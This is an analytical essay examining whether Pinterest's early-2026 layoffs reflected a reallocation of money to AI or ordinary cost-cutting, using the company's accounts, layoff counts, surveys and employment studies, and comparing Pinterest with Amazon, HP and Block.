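The progress in AI since January can't make Pinterest's layoffs a case of AI replacing workers. The board probably approved the plan on 22 January, and only systems that existed by then could already have been doing the work. Gownder estimates that such systems take 18 to 24 months to build, so Pinterest would have had to start between January and July 2024. If it had started on the day of the decision, they would have been ready between July 2027 and January 2028. Better AI has probably shortened that wait, but systems started that day would still have been finished after the decision.

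AI's recent progress helps Pinterest's case if the company cut some jobs in anticipation of what AI would do. Managers who expected AI to improve quickly were right, and their decision looks less rash now than it would have in January. But Pinterest never publicly tied particular jobs to that expectation, and being right about AI doesn't show that AI was the reason for the cuts. AI's progress matters even less to the claim that Pinterest was reallocating money, which depends on why it wanted the money in January and where the savings went.

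## What Pinterest's accounts show about the reasons and the results

Pinterest's revenue was still growing by more than 10% a year when it decided to cut jobs, though more slowly in North America, its main market. Its accounts for 2025 and 2026 are the best outside check on whether the company was paying for AI or protecting its profits, although they are better evidence of how much money moved than of managers' reasons for moving it.

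### Sales and profit before the cut

In the third quarter of 2025, revenue rose 17% to $1,049 million and net income tripled to just over $92 million, according to Media in Canada's *Pinterest reports Q3 revenue growth, record users* (2025). But Donnelly told analysts about "pockets of moderating ad spend" in the United States and Canada. So more than two months before the board probably approved the layoffs, managers knew that some advertisers were spending less.

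Revenue in the fourth quarter rose 14% to $1,319 million, slightly below analysts' average forecast. It rose only 9% in the United States and Canada. Revenue grew faster in Europe (25%) and the rest of the world (64%), but those regions together brought in only about a quarter of the total.

Pinterest then forecast revenue of $951 million to $971 million for the first quarter of 2026, or growth of 11% to 14%. Exchange rates accounted for about 3 points of that growth, so the forecast without them was 8% to 11%.

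The slowdown supports ordinary cost-cutting as the explanation for the layoffs, because it gave Pinterest a reason to save money even without any AI plans. But the slowdown was not an emergency. Free cash flow, the cash left after paying for running costs and equipment, rose by a third in 2025 to $1.25 billion, and the company ended the year with $2.5 billion in cash and securities.

Pinterest's net income fell 78%, from $1,862 million in 2024 to $417 million in 2025. Pinterest (2026) explained in its proxy statement that the main cause was a tax gain in the last quarter of 2024, which had raised that year's income.

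Companies that lose money can usually deduct those losses from later profits and so pay less tax. If a company has $100 million of past losses and pays tax at 21%, the deduction could save it $21 million, but only if it makes enough profit to use the losses. While that is doubtful, the company sets a "valuation allowance" against the $21 million, which keeps that amount off the balance sheet. Once managers expect steady profits, they remove the allowance and record the whole $21 million as a gain in one quarter, although no cash has come in.

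Pinterest did this on a much larger scale. At the end of 2025 it still held $1,592 million of such tax assets, more than the $1,445 million fall in net income, so the tax gain is probably large enough to explain the whole drop. The fall in net income supports neither explanation for the layoffs and is not a sign of a struggling business.

### How Ready and Donnelly explained the weak sales

Ready told analysts in February that the tariffs behind the big retailers' advertising cuts had been an "exogenous shock", or one from outside the company. Donnelly added that some of these retailers had also cut back in Europe as they rebalanced their spending around the world. After the US introduced a new tariff on furniture in October, advertising for home goods was about as weak as the company had forecast.

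Ready accepted some of the responsibility instead of blaming only tariffs, which are a convenient explanation because managers can't be blamed for them. He said Pinterest had not moved fast enough to help advertisers measure which sales their ads produced, while larger platforms were claiming credit for sales more aggressively. Advertisers are likely to cut spending first where they can't see what it achieves.

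Donnelly expected the retailers' advertising cuts to slow growth less in the second half of 2026, when Pinterest would be comparing its sales with quarters that were already weak. This counts slightly in favour of reallocation as the explanation for the layoffs, because a temporary problem is a poor reason to cut staff permanently. However, easier comparisons don't mean the lost advertising will return, and managers might reasonably have wanted lower costs anyway.

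Donnelly said the weak forecast for early 2026 included an allowance for disruption caused by the restructuring and the changes in sales. The layoffs were therefore partly a cause of the forecast, not just a response to it, which makes the forecast less useful as evidence of why Pinterest cut jobs.

### Where the savings were meant to go

Donnelly also told analysts that she expected the restructuring to save about $100 million a year in operating expenses, not counting share-based pay. She said Pinterest would reinvest roughly half of that, mainly in the sales overhaul and AI talent. The January filing did not include the savings estimate.

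She treated the cost of GPUs, which is part of "cost of revenue" (the direct cost of running the service), separately. She expected the extra investment there to be about 1% of revenue in 2026. Three quarters of results and the forecast for the fourth suggest revenue of about $4.8 billion for the year, so 1% is about $48 million.

| Use of the $100 million | Approximate amount | Is it for AI? |
|---|---|---|
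| Sales overhaul and AI talent | $50 million | Partly, but Pinterest gave no split |
| Extra computing, mainly GPUs | $48 million | Yes |
| Remainder | $2 million | No stated use |

On these figures, Pinterest would spend between half and nearly all of the savings on AI and keep almost none as extra profit. This is the best numerical evidence for reallocation, but it is a plan rather than a record of what happened. The savings in 2026 would be below $100 million because some employees left later in the year.

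The figures are also consistent with ordinary cost-cutting. If Pinterest would have bought the GPUs anyway, the savings from the layoffs supported its profit margin rather than paying for the GPUs.

Pinterest's other spending makes it hard to argue that it needed the $100 million a year it expected to save. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent about 20 times that amount, $1,982 million including tax, on share buybacks. It also paid $465 million for tvScientific. Even with Elliott's loan, its cash and securities fell from $2.5 billion to $1.3 billion in three months. The buybacks support the explanation that the layoffs were ordinary cost-cutting, because managers put shareholders' returns ahead of keeping cash that could have paid for computing.

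### Whether Pinterest had hired too many people

Pinterest increased its staff by about 13% in 2025, and it might have made the January layoffs simply because it had too many people. A cut of about 11.4% would have been enough to reverse the year's growth.

| Size of the cut | Jobs lost | Employees left | Compared with the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 421 | 4,844 | 178 more |
| 10% | 527 | 4,738 | 72 more |
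| 12% | 632 | 4,633 | 33 fewer |
| 15% | 790 | 4,475 | 191 fewer |

Pinterest's staff grew 13% in 2025, no faster than its revenue, which rose 17% in the third quarter and 14% in the fourth. But the company expected underlying revenue growth of only 8% to 11% in early 2026. It may therefore have hired for sales that managers no longer expected, which would be an ordinary reason to cut jobs.

Pinterest's hiring after the layoffs doesn't fit that explanation well, because a company with too many salespeople would not have refilled the jobs it cut. Donnelly told analysts that the restructuring had affected some "frontline sellers" and people working on measurement, and that the company was already "backfilling those roles". She expected the new employees to need some time to become fully productive.

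Donnelly's remark is also the clearest public evidence of which teams lost people. It is evidence against AI having replaced the salespeople, because Pinterest still wanted humans to do the work. It fits better with Ready's complaint that the sales force lacked technical skills. Pinterest seems either to have hired the wrong mix of people for its new strategy or to have decided after the strategy changed that some of its employees didn't suit it.

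Replacing salespeople with other salespeople is a reallocation, but it is a reallocation to AI only if the new people mainly sell AI tools. For these jobs, the filing's sales aim is a better explanation than either of its AI aims.

### The cost of the plan and the number of people who left

Pinterest booked $47.1 million in restructuring costs in the first quarter alone, more than the $45 million maximum it had first predicted for the whole plan. Severance and other staff costs made up $36.2 million of this, share-based pay $9.3 million and office closures $1.6 million.

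Pinterest booked another $14.3 million in the second quarter, according to PPC Land's *Pinterest Europe ad growth drops to 12 after regulators hit Asian sellers*. That brought the total to about $61.4 million, within the revised estimate of $59.6 million to $69.6 million but well above the original one.

In its quarterly report, Pinterest didn't explain the increase. It may have dismissed more people than it first planned, or people with higher pay or longer service. The overrun isn't evidence for either reallocation or ordinary cost-cutting as the motive. Even at $69.6 million, the plan would pay for itself in under nine months if it saved $100 million a year.

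By the end of March, Pinterest had almost no unpaid bills for the restructuring, so it must already have paid most of the people whose severance it had booked. It expected to record the remaining charges by the end of September. Those charges were probably for employees in countries that require consultation and for further office closures. There is no known announcement that it finished on time, and the latest known headcount is 5,265, from December 2025.

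The accounts give two rough clues to the size of the cut, the first being the estimated saving of $100 million. Divided among 790 people, that is about $127,000 each for salary, benefits and payroll taxes, which seems low for a company with so many engineers in San Francisco. Pinterest may have cut fewer than 790 jobs, dismissed many people in places where pay is lower, or subtracted the cost of replacements before giving the estimate.

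The second clue, forfeited share awards, suggests a cut of around a tenth of the workforce rather than one close to 15%. Pinterest pays its staff partly in share awards that they earn over several years, and people who leave usually lose what they haven't yet earned. Employees forfeited 4.0 million of these awards in the first quarter, about 10% of the 39.1 million outstanding at the start of the year. This is a rough guide to the size of the cut, because some of those employees resigned in the normal way, senior staff hold more awards than junior staff, and some of the people who were laid off may have kept part of their awards.

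### What Pinterest spent more on

Pinterest spent more on almost everything, apart from administration, in the first quarter of 2026 than it had a year earlier. Its revenue rose 18% over the same period, so any cost that grew more slowly took up a smaller share of revenue.

| Cost | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Change | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $199 million | $239 million | +20% | Reallocation, slightly |
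| Research and development | $332 million | $381 million | +15% | Both |
| Sales and marketing | $254 million | $318 million | +25% | A sales reorganisation |
| General and administrative | $106 million | $104 million | −2% | Ordinary cost-cutting |

Research and development spending, which should include AI engineers' pay, grew by $49 million, so Pinterest was clearly not shrinking its engineering budget to increase profit. But this spending grew more slowly than revenue, which is unexpected for a company moving most of its resources into AI. Sales and marketing spending grew fastest, both in dollars and as a percentage, which supports the view that the sales overhaul was at least as important as AI.

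Some of the increase is the cost of running tvScientific, which Pinterest had just bought and owned for about six weeks of the quarter. The figures also cover only the first two months after the layoffs, and Pinterest probably paid many of the departing employees for part of January and February.

The second quarter provides better evidence. Pinterest's *Q2 2026 Transcript* (2026) reports that cost of revenue rose 25% to $245 million because of tvScientific and extra GPU capacity. That was about 21% of revenue, up from just under 20% a year earlier. Donnelly had predicted an increase of about 1 percentage point, so Pinterest does seem to have bought the computing power it said it would, which supports the reallocation explanation.

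Operating expenses rose 13% to $629 million. Donnelly said the main reasons were a brand campaign and more sales staff, followed by research for AI and other products. Because revenue grew faster, they fell from about 56% of revenue to 53%. This more than offset the higher computing bill, and Pinterest's Adjusted EBITDA margin rose by 1.3 points to 26%. That supports ordinary cost-cutting as the explanation for the layoffs, though Donnelly credited the better profit mostly to unexpectedly high sales.

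Pinterest had a chance to put more money into AI when sales in the first half of the year were better than forecast. Instead, in August it raised its full-year margin forecast from about 29% to about 30%. Managers may have thought they were already spending as much on AI as they could use well. Even so, a company short of money for AI would probably have spent some of the extra income on it.

### Share-based pay

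Adjusted EBITDA leaves out share-based pay, which rose from $227.2 million to $324.5 million in the second quarter, PPC Land reported. That $97 million increase in one quarter was almost as large as the saving Pinterest expected from the layoffs in a full year. It was also the main reason for Pinterest's net loss of $46.7 million that quarter.

A Bank of America analyst asked Donnelly about the increase in the context of hiring AI talent. She attributed it instead to the annual round of share awards and to the lower share price, which meant that Pinterest had to issue more shares to keep its pay competitive. She also said that more of the year's cost than usual had fallen in the second quarter, which would be the highest of 2026.

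The share price explains only part of this. Giving an employee twice as many shares at half the price costs the same in dollars. The cost rises only if the company also makes up for the lost value of older awards, which Pinterest may have needed to do to keep employees. In April, it granted awards worth $881.5 million, spread over about 2.7 years.

Pinterest's accounts don't divide the new awards by job, so they don't show why the company made them. Awards mainly to AI engineers would be strong evidence of reallocation, while awards to the whole staff would mean Pinterest was paying more to keep the people it hadn't dismissed. The accounts do show that measuring the savings by Adjusted EBITDA alone understates the cost of the workforce.

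### Why AI spending is hard to find in the accounts

Companies report their costs by purpose, such as research or sales, rather than by technology, so Pinterest's AI spending is spread over at least three lines. Cost of revenue includes the GPUs that serve users and advertisers. The pay of engineers who build AI models is normally in research and development. Donnelly said the AI tools that employees use are in operating expenses, which include sales as well as research.

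Even someone inside the company couldn't sensibly divide many of its costs. An engineer might spend the morning improving Pinterest Assistant and the afternoon fixing the page where people arrange their boards, and her salary would count as research and development for both. The same chips may run both a new chatbot and the recommendations that Pinterest has offered for years.

US accounting rules require companies to break down their results by business segment, but Pinterest reports as a single segment. Unlike Google's parent company, which can report its cloud business separately, Pinterest has no separate AI business to report because it uses AI throughout its single business.

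Pinterest's agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which provides most of its computing, shows the problem. In 2021 Pinterest promised to buy at least $3.25 billion of services by April 2029. By the end of March 2026, three years before the deadline, it had spent all but $107.6 million of that, an average of about $630 million a year. In May it signed a new agreement to spend at least $4 billion over five years, an average of at least $800 million a year.

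An increase of that size is good evidence that Pinterest expected to need much more computing, which supports the reallocation explanation. The layoffs left about $50 million for computing, which would cover only about a sixteenth of the new annual minimum. But AWS also stores Pinterest's pictures and transfers its data, so with 12% more users, Pinterest would have needed a larger contract even without new AI products.

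The AWS agreement also makes the quarterly figures harder to compare. Donnelly expected cost of revenue to stay roughly flat in the third quarter because Pinterest would record some benefits of the new contract early. She said that Pinterest would continue adding GPUs, which readers might not realize from the flat figure alone.

Most of Pinterest's computing costs reduce its Adjusted EBITDA because the company mostly rents its servers. It spent only $16.3 million on property and equipment in the first quarter. Adjusted EBITDA would exclude most of the cost of any servers the company owned.

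Companies also have some freedom in what they call AI. Pinterest wrote that buying tvScientific would extend its "AI-powered performance advertising from mobile to TV". The $465 million could therefore count as AI spending or as the purchase of an advertising business.

### Engineers' output after the cut

In August, Donnelly gave analysts one figure relevant to whether AI was letting fewer people do more. The average engineer submitted 45% more pull requests per week in July than a year earlier. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues review before they go into use. The number of faults and the service's reliability had stayed about the same.

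This is better evidence of productivity than the share of code that AI writes, because it measures what each engineer produces. But an engineer can submit the same work as one large change or five small ones, and AI tools make small changes easy to produce. The average would also rise if Pinterest had mainly dismissed engineers who wrote little code. Those could include managers, if Pinterest counted them as engineers.

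The increase doesn't show that Pinterest made anticipatory cuts, though it would make any such cuts look well judged. Research spending was still rising, so if AI did let Pinterest do the same work with fewer engineers, the company used the gain to do more work instead of spending less.

### Sales and profit after the cut

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Adjusted EBITDA margin | Net income |
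|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1,049 million | 17% | 29% | $92 million |
| Fourth, 2025 | $1,319 million | 14% | 41% | about $277 million |
| First, 2026 | $1,008 million | 18% | about 20% | −$74 million |
| Second, 2026 | $1,180 million | 18% | 26% | −$47 million |
| Third, 2026 | $1,170 million | 12% | 29% | $22 million |

Pinterest did much better in the first half of 2026 than it had predicted. First-quarter revenue was $36 million above the top of its forecast. The forecast had excluded tvScientific, but that business was too small to account for the difference. In the United States and Canada, revenue growth rose from 9% at the end of 2025 to 13% in the first quarter and 18% in the second.

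Ready credited the sales overhaul and improvements to the AI that places advertisements and sets bids. Some large retailers were also spending more again. Two events raised growth temporarily. Amazon held its Prime Day sale in the second quarter instead of the third, which added about half a point, and advertising around the football World Cup added nearly another point.

Pinterest's revenue grew 11.9% in the third quarter of 2026 to about $1.17 billion, according to FinancialContent's *Pinterest (NYSE:PINS) misses Q3 2026 sales expectations, stock drops 14.2%* (2026). That was below both analysts' average forecast of $1.21 billion and Pinterest's own range of $1.19 billion to $1.21 billion. Net income fell to $21.5 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Pinterest Inc. Reveals Drop In Q3 Bottom Line* (2026). Pinterest expected revenue growth to slow again in the fourth quarter, to about 10%.

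Europe was a large part of the problem. Revenue there was flat at $193 million, according to Engage's *Pinterest cresce del 12% nel Q3 2026* (2026). Donnelly had warned in August that Asian online retailers were advertising less in Europe because of regulators' action against them, and that changes to the sales organisation would keep causing disruption. If she was right about the sales changes, the restructuring was still costing Pinterest some sales eight months after it began.

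Pinterest kept gaining users, but mostly in markets where it earns the least per user. Hutchinson reported that 17 million of the 21 million users it gained in the third quarter were outside North America and Europe. In the second quarter, Pinterest had earned about $8.30 from each user in the United States and Canada and 23 cents from each user in those markets. Popular AI features can therefore attract many users without adding much revenue.

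Pinterest's forecast for the fourth quarter implies an Adjusted EBITDA margin of about 29% for 2026, close to what Donnelly predicted in February and slightly below the 30% of 2025. Despite the savings from the layoffs, Pinterest has not become more profitable by this measure. That fits reallocation better than a plan simply to raise profit, but it doesn't rule out an attempt to stop profit from falling. Computing costs, the sales overhaul, tvScientific and the weak third quarter all held the margin down, and the accounts don't show what it would have been without the layoffs.

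## What layoff data and comparable companies show

Pinterest's accounts can't show whether the company was unusual in linking layoffs to AI. Journalists usually judge that using figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month the firm counts the job cuts US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

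### How many cuts employers blamed on AI

Employers blamed AI for 54,836 job cuts in 2025, 4.5% of the total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026). The Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government was the biggest reason that year, accounting for 293,753 cuts, according to the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026).

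AI's share has since grown to about a fifth. The table's overall totals for late 2026 come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the AI figures come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

| Period | All announced cuts | Blamed on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| January 2026 | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
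| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier. If the total had stayed the same, AI's share would have been about 12%. The number of cuts blamed on AI still grew 2.6-fold.

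The number of job cuts attributed to AI varies too much from month to month to reflect what AI can do. In June AI was the most common reason given, with 14,029 cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026). By October employers attributed almost no cuts to AI, but the November figure was more than 16 times October's. A few large announcements can cause such a swing. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, citing AI as one reason. Ohio, where it is based, had 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier, so Challenger probably counted several years of planned cuts in a single month.

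### Where Pinterest's cut went in the count

The firm's January report doesn't mention Pinterest, so how it classified Pinterest's cuts is not public. CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* named Pinterest and the chemical company Dow just before giving the AI total, which makes it look as if the total included both. It probably included Dow, because the firm noted that Dow had cited AI. Subtracting Dow's roughly 4,500 cuts would leave about 3,100 for all other companies, more than enough to include Pinterest's.

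But Pinterest had also listed a sales overhaul among its aims, and the firm seems to count each job under only one reason, since the January figures for all the reasons add up to exactly 108,435, the total number of cuts. The firm could have put Pinterest's cut under AI, put it under "restructuring", or divided it between them.

The choice would hardly affect the totals. Even 790 jobs, the most that Pinterest could have cut, would be about 10% of January's AI figure and 0.6% of the figure for the year to November. Other choices matter more, such as the firm's decision to put 20,219 cuts in 2025 under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Adding those to the AI category would have raised its share from 4.5% to 6.2%.

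Amazon announced 16,000 cuts in January, more than twice the number in the AI category, so Challenger, Gray & Christmas must have put most or all of them in other categories. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said the Amazon cuts seemed to have more to do with over-hiring and layers of management than with AI.

### Why the count can't detect AI-washing

Suppose a hotel chain and an airline each cut 500 jobs and blame AI, adding 1,000 to the count of layoffs that employers attribute to AI. The hotel chain's software has been handling its bookings for a year, but the airline has only lost passengers. If a publisher then replaces 500 proofreaders with software and calls it restructuring, the count doesn't change. It wrongly includes the airline's 500 cuts and omits the publisher's 500, and nobody could tell from the total.

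Employers may well both hide and exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Resume Genius, which helps people write resumes, surveyed 1,000 US workers who had lost their jobs in the past two years. Of these, 22% said their employer had confirmed that AI played a part, and another 31% suspected it (CPA Practice Advisor, *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role in Their Job*, 2026). Workers' suspicions are poor evidence of what employers were thinking, but they are a reason not to treat the Challenger count as a maximum for AI's real effect.

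The count puts a rough upper limit on AI-washing. If every employer that blamed AI in 2025 was lying, false claims covered 4.5% of announced cuts, plus any cuts where the employer mentioned AI but the firm recorded another reason. For 2026, the limit is about 21%. If the claims are false, the problem is much bigger in 2026, but the increase is not itself evidence that they are false.

*If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the consultancy Oxford Economics used the 2025 figure to support its suspicion that some firms were dressing up layoffs as good news. The small share is a good reason to doubt that AI was causing most layoffs, but it can't show that the employers who did blame AI were wrong.

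Tariffs further complicate Pinterest's case, because its large advertisers had cut back after tariffs squeezed their margins. Employers blamed tariffs for only 7,908 job cuts in 2025, about a seventh as many as they blamed on AI. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, told Rogelberg that talking about AI lets executives avoid admitting to investors that they have struggled with tariffs and other policy changes. The figures fit her explanation, but they would look much the same if employers hurt by tariffs had honestly blamed weak demand or a poor economy, which the firm counts separately.

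The single AI category also combines jobs replaced by AI, cuts made in anticipation of AI, and resources moved to AI work. In *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees*, Challenger told CBS News that the pressure on companies to show gains from AI "means jobs being replaced with artificial intelligence". But Procter & Gamble's plan runs to 2030, and Pinterest had talked about moving resources. If Challenger's firm did count Pinterest under AI, anyone who took the category to mean replacement would have wrongly concluded that Pinterest claimed to be replacing workers with AI.

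### The survey in which 59% admitted stressing AI

Resume.org, a resume-building website, ran the survey in which 59% of hiring managers admitted emphasising AI. It questioned 1,000 US managers in December 2025 and announced the results in *The Great Turnover* (2026) on 6 January.

According to Resume.org's report, which HR Dive quoted, the 59% emphasised AI because it "plays better with stakeholders than saying the real reason is financial constraints". That wording combines what a company says with why it says it, so a manager who emphasises AI because AI really was the reason has no obvious way to answer. It also treats hiring freezes and layoffs alike, although a company can freeze hiring without dismissing anyone. The 59% combines the 17% who said their company did exactly this with the 42% who said it did so somewhat.

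The results are also hard to reconcile. Only 55% of the managers expected their company to lay people off in 2026, but 59% said they stressed AI. Some of the 59% must have been thinking of hiring freezes, past layoffs or what they would say if layoffs happened.

The 59% figure also fits badly with the Challenger count. If that many employers were blaming AI, they should have attributed more than 7% of the cuts announced in January to it. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since one counts managers and the other counts jobs, and a small company may explain a layoff only to its own staff. But the gap is large enough to suggest that 59% is too high for formal announcements.

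In the same survey, only 9% of the managers said AI had completely replaced people in certain roles, while 44% gave AI as a main reason for layoffs. So many companies that mention AI probably haven't replaced anyone with it yet. They could be exaggerating, but they could also be cutting jobs to pay for AI or because they expect it to do the work later.

The survey is fair evidence that many managers find AI a convenient explanation, although Resume.org benefits from striking headlines about the job market. The survey does not show that there was a 59% chance of AI-washing at Pinterest.

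### Whether employment data show AI taking jobs

Economists can look at who has a job instead of relying on employers' explanations. In a report that Rogelberg described in early February 2026, the Yale Budget Lab measured the share of American workers in each kind of job and how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed.

If AI were displacing large numbers of office workers, their share of employment should fall unusually fast, and those who lost their jobs should take longer to find new ones. The researchers found that the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release in 2022, but not fast enough to suggest a major disruption, and that unemployed workers from jobs exposed to AI had not been out of work for longer than before. The lab's next known analysis, dated 14 October, also found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI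 as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

These measures can miss job losses caused by AI. If a designer loses a job at Pinterest to AI and soon finds design work elsewhere, the occupational mix and the average length of unemployment barely change. The data also don't record why employers dismissed people. Gimbel's view that AI makes a convenient scapegoat is an informed opinion about executives that her lab's figures can't confirm.

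*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found larger effects among young workers, using monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The analysis allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a company that lost customers and cut all kinds of staff equally would not produce this result. The 16% comes from the November 2025 version, which the researchers revised in August 2026.

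*Graduating into Disruption*, a 2026 US Census Bureau working paper, also reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for new graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage in data from a government household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed.

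The two graduate studies may not conflict. Fairlie and Wu's main result covers all recent graduates, so losses in a few exposed majors might not show up in the average. Also, a computer science graduate who takes a badly paid job in a shop isn't unemployed, but does lower the average earnings for that degree.

Neither result would help much in explaining Pinterest's layoffs, because employers can reduce their number of young workers by hiring fewer, without laying anyone off. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the data company Revelio Labs, told CBS News that AI was affecting hiring more than layoffs. Pinterest had increased its staff by 13% in the year before the layoffs.

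The company is also far too small to show up in national figures. US employers made 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026, according to official data cited by Gallup. Pinterest's cut of at most 790 jobs worldwide would be about one in 2,400 of those. Its explanation could therefore be true even if national data show no effect from AI, or invented even if they show that AI is eliminating jobs across the country.

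National data can at most indicate how likely it was, before looking at Pinterest itself, that AI had replaced the workers. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market research firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts, but the labor data isn’t buying it* (2026) that AI was not replacing workers en masse. That makes it less likely that AI had suddenly taken over hundreds of jobs at Pinterest. The data can't show whether Pinterest reallocated money from staff to AI, because a person dismissed to pay for computer chips looks the same in employment data as one dismissed because sales were poor.

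### Pinterest, Amazon, HP and Block

Other companies' announcements are a better guide to how much Pinterest was claiming. Amazon and HP also appeared in the *New York Times* article on AI-washing. Block, a financial technology company run by Jack Dorsey, announced layoffs in February 2026. The last column of the table is based on each company's own account.

| Company | Announced cut | What it said about AI | Type of cut |
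|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | Less than 15% of staff, January 2026 | It was moving resources to AI roles and products | Reallocation |
| Amazon | 16,000 jobs, January 2026 | Nothing explicit in its memo to staff; it wanted less bureaucracy | None of the three |
| HP | 4,000 to 6,000 jobs, November 2025 | It would use AI throughout the company to raise productivity | Anticipatory cut |
| Block | About 4,000 of 10,000 jobs, February 2026 | Smaller teams with its AI tools could do more | Replacement, partly anticipatory |

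Block made the boldest claim. In a letter to shareholders quoted by CBS News, Dorsey wrote that far fewer people, "using the tools we're building, can do more and do it better". He was claiming that AI was already good enough, but "we're building" suggests that some of the tools weren't finished. Forrester's complaint that companies cut jobs without a working AI system to fill them applies to Block. To answer it, Block would have to show which tools its staff were using before February and how much of the work of 4,000 people those tools could do.

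HP's claims were mostly about the future. It expected to save $1 billion by the end of its 2028 financial year, so evidence that AI couldn't do the work in November 2025 doesn't prove that HP made a false statement. It would be fairer to criticize HP for being too optimistic, which outsiders can check in 2028.

Amazon doesn't fit the charge of AI-washing well because it didn't blame AI when it announced the January cut. People associate the cut with AI largely because Andrew Jassy had earlier predicted a smaller workforce. Analysts who think Amazon was freeing money for data centres suspect the opposite of AI-washing, that AI mattered more than the company admitted.

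Unlike Amazon, Pinterest put AI at the centre of its explanation for the layoffs. But it claimed less for the technology than HP or Block did, because it never said outright that AI could do the dismissed employees' work or soon would. Andrew Stettner of the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, described companies in roughly this position to CBS News. He said he didn't think they were making layoffs "because they know AI can replace workers", but he did think they were putting money into AI.

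A critic therefore needs different evidence against each company. Proof that AI tools were inadequate would seriously weaken Block's explanation but would not affect Pinterest's, because the case against Pinterest depends on its budgets.

Pinterest's claim is smaller than Block's, which makes it easier to believe but also harder to disprove. If Block had to rehire thousands of people for the same work, that would show its tools weren't ready. Pinterest began refilling some of its sales jobs within weeks and could still say, perhaps truthfully, that it was moving money to AI.
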